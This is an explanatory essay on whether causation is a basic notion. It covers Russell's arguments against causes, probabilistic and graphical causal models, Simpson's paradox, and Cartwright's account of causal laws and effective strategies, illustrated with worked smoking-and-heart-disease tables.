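# Causal models of decision-making agents and whether causation must be taken as basic

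## What it means for causation to be a basic notion

A causal claim is a claim that one thing brings about another, prevents it, or makes some difference to it. Anyone choosing between two acts relies on such claims, since the choice depends on what each act would change. A causal model puts causal claims into mathematical form. In a causal model of a decision-making agent, at least one quantity is a choice, and the model gives the consequences of choosing one way or another. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on causal models, which go back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether a careful account of the world needs the notion of cause at all and, if it does, whether the notion is basic.

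The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes causal claims about particular events ("the drought caused the famine") from those about kinds of events ("drowsy driving causes crashes"). Other causal claims, such as "how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows", relate variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a height, a dose, or whether a person smokes. Causal models deal mostly with influence between variables.

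### Primitive, reducible or dispensable

A basic, or primitive, notion is one that a theory uses without defining it in terms of others. Primitivists about causation hold that it cannot be defined this way, because causal facts do not reduce to facts of any other kind. Reductionists agree that causal claims are often true but think they reduce to non-causal claims, such as claims about regularities, probabilities or flows of energy. Eliminativists want to drop causal claims from serious theory because they think it does not need them. Bertrand Russell made this position famous in 1912.

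The wish to reduce causation owes much to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* recounts his argument that people observe one event regularly following another, but never the first making the second happen. If so, it is hard to see how people could know any causal claims unless those claims reduce to claims about what can be observed.

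According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), most attempts to reduce causation follow one of two ideas: causing is making more likely, or causing is physically producing. Both have trouble with some cases. For the first, suppose Pam throws a brick through a window, and Bob, who has better aim, holds his own throw when he sees her. Pam's brick broke the window, but her throw may have made the window less likely to break. For the second, suppose Pam releases a catch on a catapult, which launches the brick. Releasing the catch surely causes the window to break, but no energy passes from the catch to the brick. Philosophers have revised both ideas many times and found new counterexamples to the revisions. A recent Cambridge survey, *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews six families of accounts and concludes that none gives a complete reductive analysis.

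Primitivists take this record as evidence for their view. They add that the proposed reductions tend to be circular, because one seems to need causal knowledge already to tell a law from an accidental regularity, or to decide what to hold fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise. They also offer a thought experiment in which two wizards each cast a spell to turn a prince into a frog. Each spell has an even chance of working, and the prince becomes a frog. The first wizard's spell may have done it, or the second's, or both. These look like three different possibilities, although the laws and the visible events are the same in all of them. A reductionist can deny that the three differ, so the case will mostly persuade people already inclined towards primitivism.

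Primitivism has its own difficulty with Hume's question, since causation over and above the pattern of events would seem to be unknowable. Some primitivists reply that people feel causation directly, for instance in pressure on the body, and others that people infer it as the best explanation of what they see. Primitivism also risks strengthening the case for eliminativism. If causation must be either irreducible or nonexistent, and science can do its work without it, then denying that it exists starts to look attractive.

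But eliminating causation would require philosophers to rebuild their accounts of perception, action, responsibility and explanation, which all rely on it. Causes never appear in the equations of physics, but reductionists can fairly reply that laws and explanations don't appear there either, and nobody proposes to give those up for that reason.

Much of the present debate falls between these positions. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes failing to define a concept from failing to reduce what it refers to. Causal relations might depend wholly on non-causal facts even if the concept of cause cannot be defined. If so, the many failed definitions support primitivism less than primitivists suppose. A related view is neo-Russellianism, which PhilPapers describes as the view that causation is a non-fundamental, higher-level phenomenon. On this view, physics at the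 bottom level contains no causes, but smoking can still cause heart disease, much as a gas can have a temperature although no single molecule has one. Weaver (2025) disputes the claim about physics in *Causation in Physics*, arguing that some of the best physical theories need causation in their account of what exists.

Philosophers disagree about what causation is. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) asked around 2,000 philosophers 100 questions. Of the 892 respondents to the question on causation, about 37% accepted or leaned towards a counterfactual or difference-making account, 23% a process or production account, 21% the view that causation is primitive, and 4% the view that it does not exist (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). These answers do not cleanly separate reductionists from non-reductionists, because a philosopher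 can think that causes are difference-makers and still doubt that anyone can describe difference-making without causal words.

In a second sense, a notion is basic if a theory uses it without defining it, regardless of what the world contains. Peano's axioms for arithmetic use the notion of "successor" without defining it, while set theory defines it, but the numbers are the same either way. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) leaves "cause" undefined and assumes only that causes make a difference to their effects. A statistician can work from that assumption while remaining neutral about whether causation is fundamental, or even while thinking it reducible. Conversely, someone might hold that causation is fundamental to reality and yet have a theory of decision that never uses the word.

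There are two disputes, one about the world and one about what a theory must contain to do a particular job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics*, following the philosopher James Woodward, similarly distinguishes the question of what makes causal claims true from the question of what purposes causal thinking serves. Arguments about choice and action belong mainly to the second dispute. They can show that an agent needs causal notions without showing that physics needs them.

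### Probabilities and arrows

The most natural thing to reduce causation to is probability, and following the attempt takes a few tools. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of the B-cases that are also A-cases:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

A pack of 52 cards has 12 face cards, 4 of them kings, so the probability that a card is a king, given that it is a face card, is one third. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. Otherwise they are correlated, in the broad sense used in the literature on causal models.

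Two variables can be correlated without either influencing the other. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but both have a common cause, a drop in air pressure. In the simplest version of the case, among days with the same air pressure, the barometer gives no further information about storms. Philosophers say that the air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm.

A directed acyclic graph represents such arrangements as variables joined by arrows that never lead back to the variable they started from. In a causal reading, an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y by a route that does not pass through the other variables in the graph. Whether an influence is direct therefore depends on which variables the modeller has included. An arrow also implies something about what would happen if someone set X from outside, and structural equations specify this exactly.

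Three variables in a row can have three shapes, apart from reversals:

| Shape | Case | Are X and Y correlated? | And among cases with the same Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Z → Y | A drug (X) changes a blood chemical (Z), which alone affects the risk of heart disease (Y) | Yes | No |
| Fork: X ← Z → Y | Heavy drinking (Z) leads people to sleep in their clothes (X) and to wake with a headache (Y) | Yes | No |
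| Collider: X → Z ← Y | Anxiety (X) and weight (Y) each raise blood pressure (Z) | No | Yes |

The chain and the fork come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), and the collider comes from Papineau's *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025). In the collider, anxiety and weight may be unrelated in the population, but among people with high blood pressure, those who are not heavy are more likely to be anxious than those who are, because something has to account for their blood pressure.

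The rule known as d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. Take any path between X and Y, following arrows in either direction. A set of known variables blocks the path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The path contains a variable that is not a collider on it, and that variable is in the known set.
- The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the known set.

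If the known set blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them. X and Y are then independent given that set, provided the Markov condition holds. This condition links graphs to probabilities by assuming that, once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects carry further information about it. Many systems satisfy the condition, though measurements on entangled quantum particles appear to violate it.

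The table matters for reduction because a chain and a fork produce the same pattern of independence, so we could not tell them apart even if we knew that pattern perfectly. A collider produces a different pattern. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, proved that the probabilities fix the graph if we also know which variables come earlier and grant some technical conditions. However, one of those conditions is that the graph omits no common cause, which is a causal assumption. Papineau gives an example in which this condition fails. If social class caused both anxiety and high blood pressure, the correlations among anxiety, weight and blood pressure could be exactly as before, but the arrow from anxiety to blood pressure would be a mistake.

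A reductionist can answer that adding variables exposes such mistakes, so the true causal order is whatever pattern survives in the end. Papineau defended a theory of this kind in 1992 and 2001 and now rejects it. The problem is that a cause can be uncorrelated with its effect. Suppose a bell rings whenever two fair coins show the same face. Each coin helps determine whether the bell rings, yet the bell rings half the time whichever way the first coin lands, so neither coin on its own is correlated with the ringing. Papineau now reduces causation to the laws underlying the correlations. In these systems of laws, each quantity depends on earlier ones and on a background term, and all the background terms are independent of one another. Writing the same laws in the wrong order generally destroys that independence, and this gives causation its direction. This is a serious proposal for reduction,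 but it requires much more than correlations. As for correlations alone, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a consensus, with some dissent, that no account of causation in terms of probability can avoid relying on causal concepts.

### Smokers who exercise

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes laws of association, which describe how often quantities occur together, from causal laws, which state what produces what. One of her examples concerns smoking, exercise and heart disease. She gives no figures, so those below are invented.

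In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, half exercise. Smokers make up 80% of those who exercise and 20% of those who don't. Each cell gives the number of people in that group with heart disease.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Exercisers | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Non-exercisers | 60 of 100 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Everyone | 140 of 500 (28%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

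Smokers have a rate of heart disease 10 percentage points higher than non-smokers, both among people who exercise and among people who don't. But in the population as a whole, smokers' rate is 14 points lower.

The arithmetic is sound. Each overall rate is an average of the rates in the two exercise groups, weighted by how many people fall into each:

- Smokers: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%
- Non-smokers: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

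Most smokers here exercise, while most non-smokers do not, and people who exercise seldom get heart disease. If exercisers and non-exercisers smoked at the same rate, the reversal could not occur.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described it around 1900. It also appeared in real data early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China within every age group.

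The table captures every law of association among the three variables, since we can use it to calculate the probability of any of them given any of the others. But it is compatible with more than one causal story. People who exercise may be drawn to smoking, or smokers may take up exercise to offset the harm, which would make exercise an effect of smoking. Either story can produce every number in the table, and a larger sample of the same three variables would not show which is true. Someone deciding whether to smoke therefore has two comparisons that support opposite choices, and needs a further assumption to say what the choice would change.

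## Russell's arguments that advanced science does without causes

Bertrand Russell thought that a finished science would have no use for causes, and so no use for this further assumption. He made his case to the Aristotelian Society in November 1912. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1913) called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that, like the monarchy, survives only because people wrongly think it harmless. He wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause" altogether.

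To find out what philosophers meant by causation, Russell looked in a philosophical dictionary, which gave three definitions that contradicted one another. From these he worked out the most precise law he could: for every event e₁, there is an event e₂ and a length of time τ such that, whenever e₁ occurs, e₂ follows after τ. He spends much of the lecture arguing that this law is false and that scientists do not use it. How far this undermines causation depends on whether causes have to obey such a law, and several of the replies deny that they do.

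### The gap between cause and effect

One of the dictionary's definitions has the effect begin immediately after the cause ends. Russell objected that no two instants are next to each other, since there is always another in between. A cause that touches its effect must therefore last for some time. If it changes during that time, only its last part touches the effect. The earlier part could have been different without changing the effect, so we should not count it as part of the cause. The same argument applies to whatever remains, so we never arrive at the cause. If the cause does not change, it must exist unaltered for a while and then suddenly produce its effect. Russell thought that this would be very strange and that nature contains no such causes. He concluded that some stretch of time must separate a cause from its effect.

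Something can happen between a cause and its effect that prevents the effect. Russell imagines putting a penny in a slot machine and an earthquake upsetting the machine before he can take his ticket. To guarantee the ticket, he could count the absence of earthquakes, and of anything else nearby that might interfere, as part of the cause, but each addition makes the cause less likely to recur. Once the cause includes the whole surroundings, it will almost certainly never recur, so a law about what follows it is useless.

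The step about neighbouring instants is less secure, because it relies on the dictionary's assumption that an effect has only one cause. Without that assumption, every earlier stage of a continuous process can count as a cause of the later stages, and there need not be a gap. The earthquake is harder to deal with, because any cause that comes well before its effect leaves time for an earthquake to intervene. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025), in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack*, consider this the better of Russell's two main arguments. If a cause is described fully enough to guarantee its effect, it does not recur.

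Eagle (2007), in *Pragmatic Causation*, blames the assumption that a cause determines its effect, meaning that the cause and the laws of nature together imply the effect. Suppose Slim shoots Bruce, and Bruce dies. The shot did not determine the death, since Slim might have missed, or Sharon might have thrown herself in the way. A cause that did determine it would have to include everything that might have interfered, perhaps every past event that could have influenced Bruce. A bystander who stood still would then be as much a part of the cause as Slim, and identifying such a cause would not help anyone trying to prevent shootings.

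Eagle proposes that a cause need only make a difference: if Slim had not fired, Bruce would not have died. The logic of such counterfactual statements is different. If A implies B, then A together with any further fact also implies B, which is why a determining cause has to provide for every possible interference. Counterfactuals do not follow this rule, so all of these can be true at once:

- If Slim had not fired, Bruce would not have died.
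- If Slim had not fired but Sharon had, Bruce would have died.
- If Slim had not fired, and Sharon had fired and missed, Bruce would not have died.

Jovanović and Lazarević explain why this works with the example of a coffee machine. Pressing the button does not always produce coffee, because the machine may be unplugged or short of money. But this time the machine was plugged in and someone had paid. We hold those facts fixed when we ask what would have happened if no one had pressed the button. There would have been no coffee, so pressing the button was a cause. They credit this solution to the philosopher David Lewis, who built on a remark of Hume's. Hume had defined a cause as an event of a kind that is always followed by events of another kind, and then added "in other words" that without the first event the second would not have occurred. The two definitions are not equivalent, and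 Russell's dilemma affects only the first.

The solution requires someone to decide which facts to hold fixed, and primitivists suspect that this already takes causal knowledge. Eagle also thinks a deeper problem, which he calls the causal exclusion problem, underlies Russell's arguments. If the complete physical state of the world a minute earlier was enough to bring about Bruce's death, the shot seems to play no further part in causing it. Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, describe a well-known version about minds and brains. If a brain state fully accounts for an action, then a thought can also have caused it only if the thought reduces to the brain state or the action had two sufficient causes. Eagle responds that causal talk is justified by what people use it for. That may satisfy someone who needs causes for planning, but it offers a primitivist very little.

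### Equations in place of causes

Russell next argues that as a science advances, scientists find that more and more circumstances are relevant, and they stop using simple rules of the form "same cause, same effect". People first noticed, for example, that unsupported bodies fall. Physicists then wanted to know how fast, which depends on the shape of the body and the density of the air. In a vacuum the rule looked perfectly uniform to Galileo, but later measurements showed that latitude and altitude matter, and in theory the positions of the sun and moon do too.

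Equations replace them. For bodies that attract one another by gravity, Newton's law gives the acceleration of each from the positions of all the others:

aᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ G mⱼ (rⱼ − rᵢ) / |rⱼ − rᵢ|³

Here rᵢ is the position of body i, mⱼ is the mass of body j, and G is a constant. Given the positions and velocities at one instant, we can in principle calculate the positions at any other. Russell argued that nothing in such a system can be called a cause or an effect, and that "there is merely a formula". The law holds even if the planets never return to the same arrangement, because the relation between their arrangement and their accelerations stays the same.

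Russell also claimed that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences. This was wrong, at least about later science. Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who observed around 1970 that nearly every issue of the journal *Physical Review* had an article with "cause" or "causality" in its title. Ross and Spurrett searched the archive of the journal *Science* from October 1995 to June 2003 and found "cause" in 8,288 documents, about eight times as many as contained "soil".

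Word counts do not settle much, however. Ross and Spurrett agree with Russell that scientists rarely look for invariable sequences. They hold that scientists who write about causes are mostly describing how one thing depends on many others, which is what Russell thought scientists should do, but they see no good reason not to call this causal. A follower of Russell can reply that the word is then only a label, which physicists could drop without losing anything. Answering this reply requires a case in which physicists would lose something by dropping a causal assumption.

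The philosopher Mathias Frisch offers one from the theory of dispersion, which describes how light of different frequencies passes through matter. Suppose a material responds to light in proportion to the light's electric field E. Its response R at time t is then a sum of contributions from the field at other times:

R(t) = ∫ χ(t − t′) E(t′) dt′

The function χ(τ) gives the strength of the response after a delay τ. The formula itself allows negative delays, in which the material would respond before the light arrived. Physicists exclude these by requiring that χ(τ) = 0 whenever τ < 0, which they call a causality condition.

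The condition has consequences that physicists can measure. A flash of light is a sum of waves of many frequencies. Each wave goes on for ever, but they cancel out except during the flash. Suppose a pane of glass absorbed one of these waves and left the others alone. The others would no longer cancel before the flash, so light would come out of the glass before any had gone in. To prevent this, the glass has to shift the other waves by just the right amounts. How much a material absorbs at every frequency therefore fixes how much it bends light at each one, up to a constant. In symbols, writing χ̂(ω) for the response at frequency ω,

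Re χ̂(ω) = (1/π) p.v. ∫ Im χ̂(ω′) / (ω′ − ω) dω′.

The imaginary part, Im, describes absorption, and the real part, Re, describes bending. The abbreviation p.v. refers to a standard way of handling the point where the denominator is zero.

Frisch argues that the causality condition adds physical content here. Norton (2009) replies on behalf of a sceptical tradition, which doubts that the sciences rest on any independent principle of causality. A simple model of the glass gives the sceptics some support. It treats each electron as a weight on a spring, slowed by friction:

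x″ + γx′ + ω₀²x = F(t)

If F is a brief kick and the motion has to stay within bounds at all times, the equation has only one solution, in which the electron is at rest until the kick and then swings less and less. The causality condition therefore follows without anyone assuming it. But the friction term is already asymmetric between past and future, and someone who agrees with Frisch can ask where that asymmetry comes from.

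Frisch also gives the example of astronomers who see points of light at different times and places and conclude that they are looking at one star, because the pattern would be extremely improbable without a common cause. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Causal Reasoning in Physics* finds that such examples show causal principles to be much more common in parts of physics than Russell's followers tend to admit. But the examples show how physicists reason, and Russell could still be right that the basic equations contain no causes.

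Jovanović and Lazarević think that causal realism, the view that causal relations exist independently of human minds, can be true even if there are no fundamental causes. Similarly, physicists gave up the idea that heat was a fluid without concluding that heat was unreal.

### Past and future

Newton's equation works equally well forwards and backwards in time. From the planets' present positions and velocities, an astronomer can calculate an eclipse a thousand years ago as well as one a thousand years ahead. Russell concluded that the future "determines" the past in exactly the same sense that the past determines the future. But causation is supposed to run in only one direction. If throwing a brick caused a window to break, the window's breaking did not cause the throw. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022) describes this as Russell's most influential argument, and philosophers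 now call it the Directionality Argument.

Farr and Reutlinger (2013), in *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, state the argument from time symmetry as follows. If the fundamental laws were causal, they would be asymmetric in time, but they are symmetric in time, so they are not causal. This argument is ambiguous because "symmetric in time" can mean two things.

Time symmetry can mean time-reversal invariance, which means that whenever the laws allow a sequence of states, they also allow the reversed sequence, with velocities and similar quantities reversed too. Farr and Reutlinger think the argument fails on this reading. If the laws allow a planet to orbit clockwise, they also allow it to orbit anticlockwise, but these are different histories, and earlier states might produce later ones in both. The philosopher Tim Maudlin holds a view of this kind.

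It can also mean that dependence runs both ways, so that the state at one time, together with the laws, implies what happens before and after. This reading is closer to what Russell wrote, and Farr and Reutlinger think it makes the argument plausible. If each state of the world depends on every other, the dependence is mutual, unlike causation.

They show that a law can determine both the past and the future without being time-reversal invariant. Their example is a law that some quantity M rises by one unit every second. In reverse, M would fall, which the law forbids, so the law is not time-reversal invariant. But if M is 2 now, the law implies that it was 1 a second ago and will be 3 a second from now.

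A common objection to Russell appeals to violations of time-reversal invariance. Jovanović and Lazarević point out that physicists have found such violations in the weak interactions, which are responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. But a law can violate time-reversal invariance and still fix the past from the present, as the law about M does, so these experiments do not by themselves refute the better version of the argument. Chance in quantum measurement might be a stronger objection. *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026), which sides with Russell, argues that it is not, because measurement results leave the past just as uncertain as the future.

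Even the better version must also assume, as Farr and Reutlinger acknowledge, that we may believe in fundamental causes only if they appear explicitly in the laws of fundamental physics. Maudlin believes that earlier states produce later ones mainly because people experience time as passing, which is not a reason drawn from physics. Followers of Russell object that if causes lay beyond physics, nobody could find out about them and they would make no practical difference. Eagle suggests that the dispute could be avoided if causation combines two-way determination with an asymmetry from somewhere else, such as the increase of entropy (roughly, disorder) over time.

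Russell anticipated the objection that people can change the future but not the past. He replied that nobody can make the future other than it will be, either, and that it is useless to wish away an eclipse you know is coming. To the further objection that our wishes sometimes affect the future but never the past, he answered that this is a tautology, because an effect is by definition later than its cause. He thought the past and future feel different mostly because we remember only the past.

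Price thinks Russell went wrong here. Suppose the lottery was drawn yesterday and you have not heard the result. It is useless to try now to make your ticket the winner, and reserving the word "effect" for later events does not explain why. Most attempts to explain this start from the position of someone deciding what to do.

### Causes and the will

Russell thought people believe in causes because they picture them as acts of will. We want something, we act, and it happens, so we imagine that a cause makes its effect happen in a similar way. He blamed this picture for several old maxims, including that a cause compels its effect and that a cause cannot operate once it has ceased to exist. He said that compulsion involves a thwarted desire, so it makes no sense where there are no desires.

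A weaker maxim is that the cause determines the effect but the effect does not determine the cause. The usual evidence is that an effect can have many possible causes. For example, a man's death might be due to poison, illness or a fall. Russell replied that this is only because we describe the death vaguely and the causes precisely. If the cause is a dose of arsenic and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, then one cause has many possible effects, because the dose does not determine most of that state.

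Eagle would say that the comparison should be between two local events, since those are what people normally call causes and effects. A local event may then guarantee a later one, but not vice versa. This is a fair reply to the arsenic example, but it does not give causation a reliable direction. A footprint on a beach more or less guarantees that someone walked there, though walking there does not guarantee that a footprint remains.

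Russell's account of where the idea of a cause comes from is partly right. Ross and Spurrett conclude from psychological research that the everyday notion combines an agent of change, some force or influence that passes from it, and a direction from past to future. But the research does not suggest that people think in terms of invariable sequences. Children between three and five can work out how to prevent a process that they have only ever seen running. If the idea of a cause comes from acting on things, that may be a reason to keep it out of fundamental physics, but it is hardly a reason for people who act to give it up.

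### What Russell kept

Russell allowed probable sequences to stand in for causes in daily life and in young sciences. In this sense, striking a match causes it to light, even though damp matches fail, and he accepted that night would also count as a cause of day. Mature sciences instead use functional relations, which give the state of a system at one time from its state at others. He saw that the claim that such relations exist risked being trivial, since any motion is some function of time. His partial remedy was to require that laws of nature not include the date as a variable.

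Russell's most important concession concerns what he called practically isolated systems. A system is relatively isolated if, within some margin of error, it would behave the same way whatever the rest of the universe were like. It is practically isolated if some states of the rest of the universe would upset it, but there is reason to believe that those states do not occur. The earth is relatively isolated with respect to falling bodies but not with respect to tides. Russell thought that people who say A causes B have had what he called the good fortune to find a very simple practically isolated system, in which B follows A as long as nothing interferes.

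Russell softened his position further in later life. Frisch (2020), in *Notes to Causation in Physics*, points out that in 1927 Russell wrote that "all science rests upon induction and causality". In 1948 he put forward a theory of "causal lines", which Jovanović and Lazarević see as a forerunner of theories that identify causation with physical processes. His neo-Russellian followers have softened his position too. According to *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025), they do not usually reject causation altogether. Their view is therefore close to the modest realism of Jovanović and Lazarević, who also do without fundamental causes. The main remaining disagreement is that some of Russell's followers think causation depends partly on the point of view of agents, which Jovanović and Lazarević deny.

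Russell thought that isolated systems help people discover laws but have no theoretical importance in a finished science. But nobody who models part of the world has a finished science. A model of a patient or a market leaves out almost everything, and the modeller has to assume that the rest will not upset the results. Russell warned that nobody can prove this in advance. We infer it because the regularities have held so far.

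Someone deciding how to act needs more than regularities that pass Russell's test. The link between a falling barometer and a storm passes, because a storm usually follows as long as nobody tampers with the barometer. But pushing the needle down by hand interferes from outside the system, and no storm follows. To choose well, people have to know which regularities would survive their own interference, and they cannot learn this just by watching barometers that nobody touches. Cartwright's reply to Russell starts from this need.

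## Effective strategies and the case that causal laws cannot be given up

Cartwright begins with a letter from TIAA, which sold life insurance to college teachers. The company admitted that buying a policy would not make her live longer, but pointed out that its policyholders live longer, on average, than customers of companies that serve the general public. College teachers tend to be healthy, and they would live just as long without the insurance.

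Buying life insurance and giving up smoking are both associated with living longer, but only giving up smoking is an effective way to live longer. Cartwright thinks that differences like this are objective. For example, French canal builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets was useless. Both findings were true regardless of what the builders believed or how much the oil cost, though the cost affects whether spraying is worthwhile.

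She agrees with Russell that causal laws cannot be derived from laws of association, but she rejects his claim that laws of association are the only laws. If they were, she argues, nothing would make giving up smoking a better strategy than buying insurance.

People sometimes try to get one thing by producing another that is merely associated with it. In *Causal Fictionalism*, Eagle (2023) gives the example of Melanesia in the Second World War, where airstrips were associated with deliveries of clothing and medicine. Some islanders built mock airstrips, but no goods came, because the real airstrips and the deliveries had a common cause. Eagle adds that the actual history is more complicated.

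### Causes and probabilities

The philosopher Wesley Salmon found another counterexample to the idea that a cause makes its effect more probable. Someone picks one of two radioactive samples at random and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. Polonium has a 90% chance of producing a large number of clicks, and uranium has a 10% chance, so the overall chance is 50%. Picking the uranium lowers the chance of many clicks from 50% to 10%, but if the counter then clicks many times, the uranium caused it.

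According to Cartwright, the uranium seems to lower the chance only because the polonium is absent whenever the uranium is present. If we hold fixed whether there is polonium, adding uranium makes clicks more likely. All the counterexamples she knows work in the same way, so she proposes that a cause raises the probability of its effect in every situation where the other causal factors are fixed. She calls such situations causally homogeneous. Her condition CC is:

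C causes E if and only if P(E | C and Kⱼ) > P(E | Kⱼ) for every Kⱼ.

Each Kⱼ describes which factors on a list are present and which are absent, so a list of n factors gives 2ⁿ descriptions. The list must include everything that causes or prevents E, except C itself and anything C causes, and nothing else.

In the smoking example, suppose that exercise is the only other causal factor in heart disease and that smoking does not influence whether people exercise. Among exercisers, 20% of smokers have heart disease, compared with 18% of exercisers overall. Among non-exercisers, 60% of smokers have it, compared with 52% of non-exercisers overall. Smoking raises the probability of heart disease in both groups, so it counts as a cause.

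The list leaves out the effects of C because C may work through them. If smoking harms the heart by damaging arteries, a comparison among people with equally damaged arteries could make smoking look harmless. Cartwright admits that her rule leaves out too much, since a factor that C can cause may have had a different cause in a particular case, but she keeps it because she has no better one.

Some causes also seem to fail the test. Swallowing acid can kill, and so can swallowing alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. Acid therefore does not raise the probability of death in every situation. Cartwright answers that the cause of death is swallowing acid without alkali. She argues that we cannot make every factor a cause just by listing enough exceptions, because each exception must involve another factor that itself passes the test, and there may not be one.

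A harder problem is the direction of causation. If heart disease is more probable among smokers, smoking is also more probable among people with heart disease. Cartwright thinks CC avoids this symmetry because the other causes of heart disease differ from the other causes of smoking. But this difference is not enough in the smoking example if exercise is the only thing that influences whether people smoke. Among exercisers, 89% of those with heart disease smoke, compared with 80% of all exercisers. Among non-exercisers, the figures are 23% and 20%. CC would therefore count heart disease as a cause of smoking. To prevent this, we have to add that causes come before their effects, or assume that a full list of causes would determine who smokes.

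### Measuring how well a strategy works

Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, needs to know how good the possible outcomes are and how effective each act is at bringing them about. It was customary to measure the effectiveness of a strategy S for a goal G by the conditional probability P(G | S). The insurance letter shows why this fails. Other philosophers proposed using the probability that a person would live long if she bought the policy. Cartwright objected that nobody had a settled way to test probabilities of this kind, and she wanted a measure that used only the probabilities of actual events. Her formula SC counts S as an effective strategy for G in a given situation if and only if

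Σⱼ P(G | S and Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ) > Σⱼ P(G | Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ).

The sums run over every arrangement of the other causal factors that is possible in that situation. Suppose a person does not yet know whether she will exercise, and let G be heart disease. Half the population exercises, so:

- With smoking: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%
- Overall: 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 52% = 35%

Smoking promotes heart disease, so anyone who wants to avoid it has a reason not to smoke. Only 28% of the smokers had heart disease, because 80% of them exercise. SC uses the share of exercisers in the whole population rather than the share among smokers, because taking up smoking does not make anyone exercise. If smoking and exercise were uncorrelated, the two calculations would give the same result.

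Papineau recommends a similar average but compares acting with not acting. Here the rates are 40% with smoking and 30% without, so smoking adds 10 percentage points. This is the better comparison for someone making a choice, because the overall rate already includes people who smoke. The two methods can disagree when an act helps in some situations and harms in others. Suppose smoking raised the risk by 10 points among exercisers and lowered it by 5 among everyone else, with as many smokers in each group as before. Smoking would then add 2.5 points under Papineau's method but subtract 1 point under SC.

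### Which groups to compare

Both methods depend on how we divide up the population. If we don't divide it by exercise, smoking looks like a way to prevent heart disease. Cartwright argues that dividing by too many factors is just as bad. Any association between two variables can be reversed by dividing the population by a third variable that is correlated with both in the right way, whether or not that variable affects the outcome.

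Her example is the graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women. The school rejected women at a much higher rate than men. But when the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues compared applicants department by department, they found that women did about as well as men in most of the 85 departments, and better in some. Women had tended to apply to departments with high rejection rates.

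Dividing applicants by department seems to clear the university. Nobody would accept the same defence if Bickel and colleagues had divided applicants by how well they roller-skated, even if the difference between men and women had disappeared. Cartwright says this is because we already know that applying to an oversubscribed department gets people rejected, and we have no reason to think that roller-skating does.

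One could object that any such pattern with roller-skating would be an accident of the data and absent from the true probabilities. Cartwright replies that misleading correlations can pass every statistical test and persist across time and across samples, so the objector has to explain which probabilities count as true. That demand is fair, but the objector can partly meet it. If we hold fixed all the real causes of rejection, the Markov condition implies that roller-skating carries no further information about rejection, unless it is an effect of rejection. Holding fixed an effect of the outcome is more dangerous. Nearly everyone who takes heart medicine has heart disease, so a comparison among people who take it would hide most of the harm smoking does.

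The Berkeley case is also less simple than Cartwright makes it. If being a woman influenced where people applied, then department is an effect of being a woman and, under her rule, we should not hold it fixed. The rule then implies that being a woman did make rejection more likely. The comparison by department tests only whether departments treated male and female applicants differently, which is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination in admissions.

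The same issue can reverse the advice about smoking. So far we have assumed that smoking has no influence on exercise. Suppose instead that smokers take up exercise to offset the harm. Exercise is now an effect of smoking, so we should not hold it fixed. If there are no other causal factors, the right comparison is between all smokers and all non-smokers:

| Assumption | Heart disease if one smokes | Heart disease if one does not | Better choice for the heart |
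|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking does not influence exercise | 40% | 30% | Not smoking |
| Smoking influences exercise | 28% | 42% | Smoking |

On the second assumption, smoking still directly raises the risk by 10 points. But it also raises the chance of exercising from 20% to 80%, and exercise lowers the risk by 40 points. The indirect benefit is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points, so smoking lowers the risk by 14 points overall. Someone who can decide about exercise separately should exercise and not smoke, which gives a risk of 10%. For someone whose only choice is whether to smoke, the same table supports opposite advice depending on whether smoking influences exercise or exercise influences smoking.

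For this reason CC cannot define causation. The word "causes" appears on the left of the condition, and we need it again on the right to say which factors belong on the list. CC does limit which causal laws can go with which laws of association, and Cartwright notes that some sets of probabilities are compatible with only one set of causal laws. In general, though, two worlds could have all the same laws of association but different causal laws.

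### Cartwright's later doubts

Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, still accepted her conclusion but said that her argument for it "was no good". CC tests what a cause does when everything else stays the same, but people who act on a causal law usually change other things too. For example, California quickly reduced class sizes statewide to improve reading. The state did not have enough classrooms or qualified teachers, and poor teaching and facilities offset the benefits of smaller classes.

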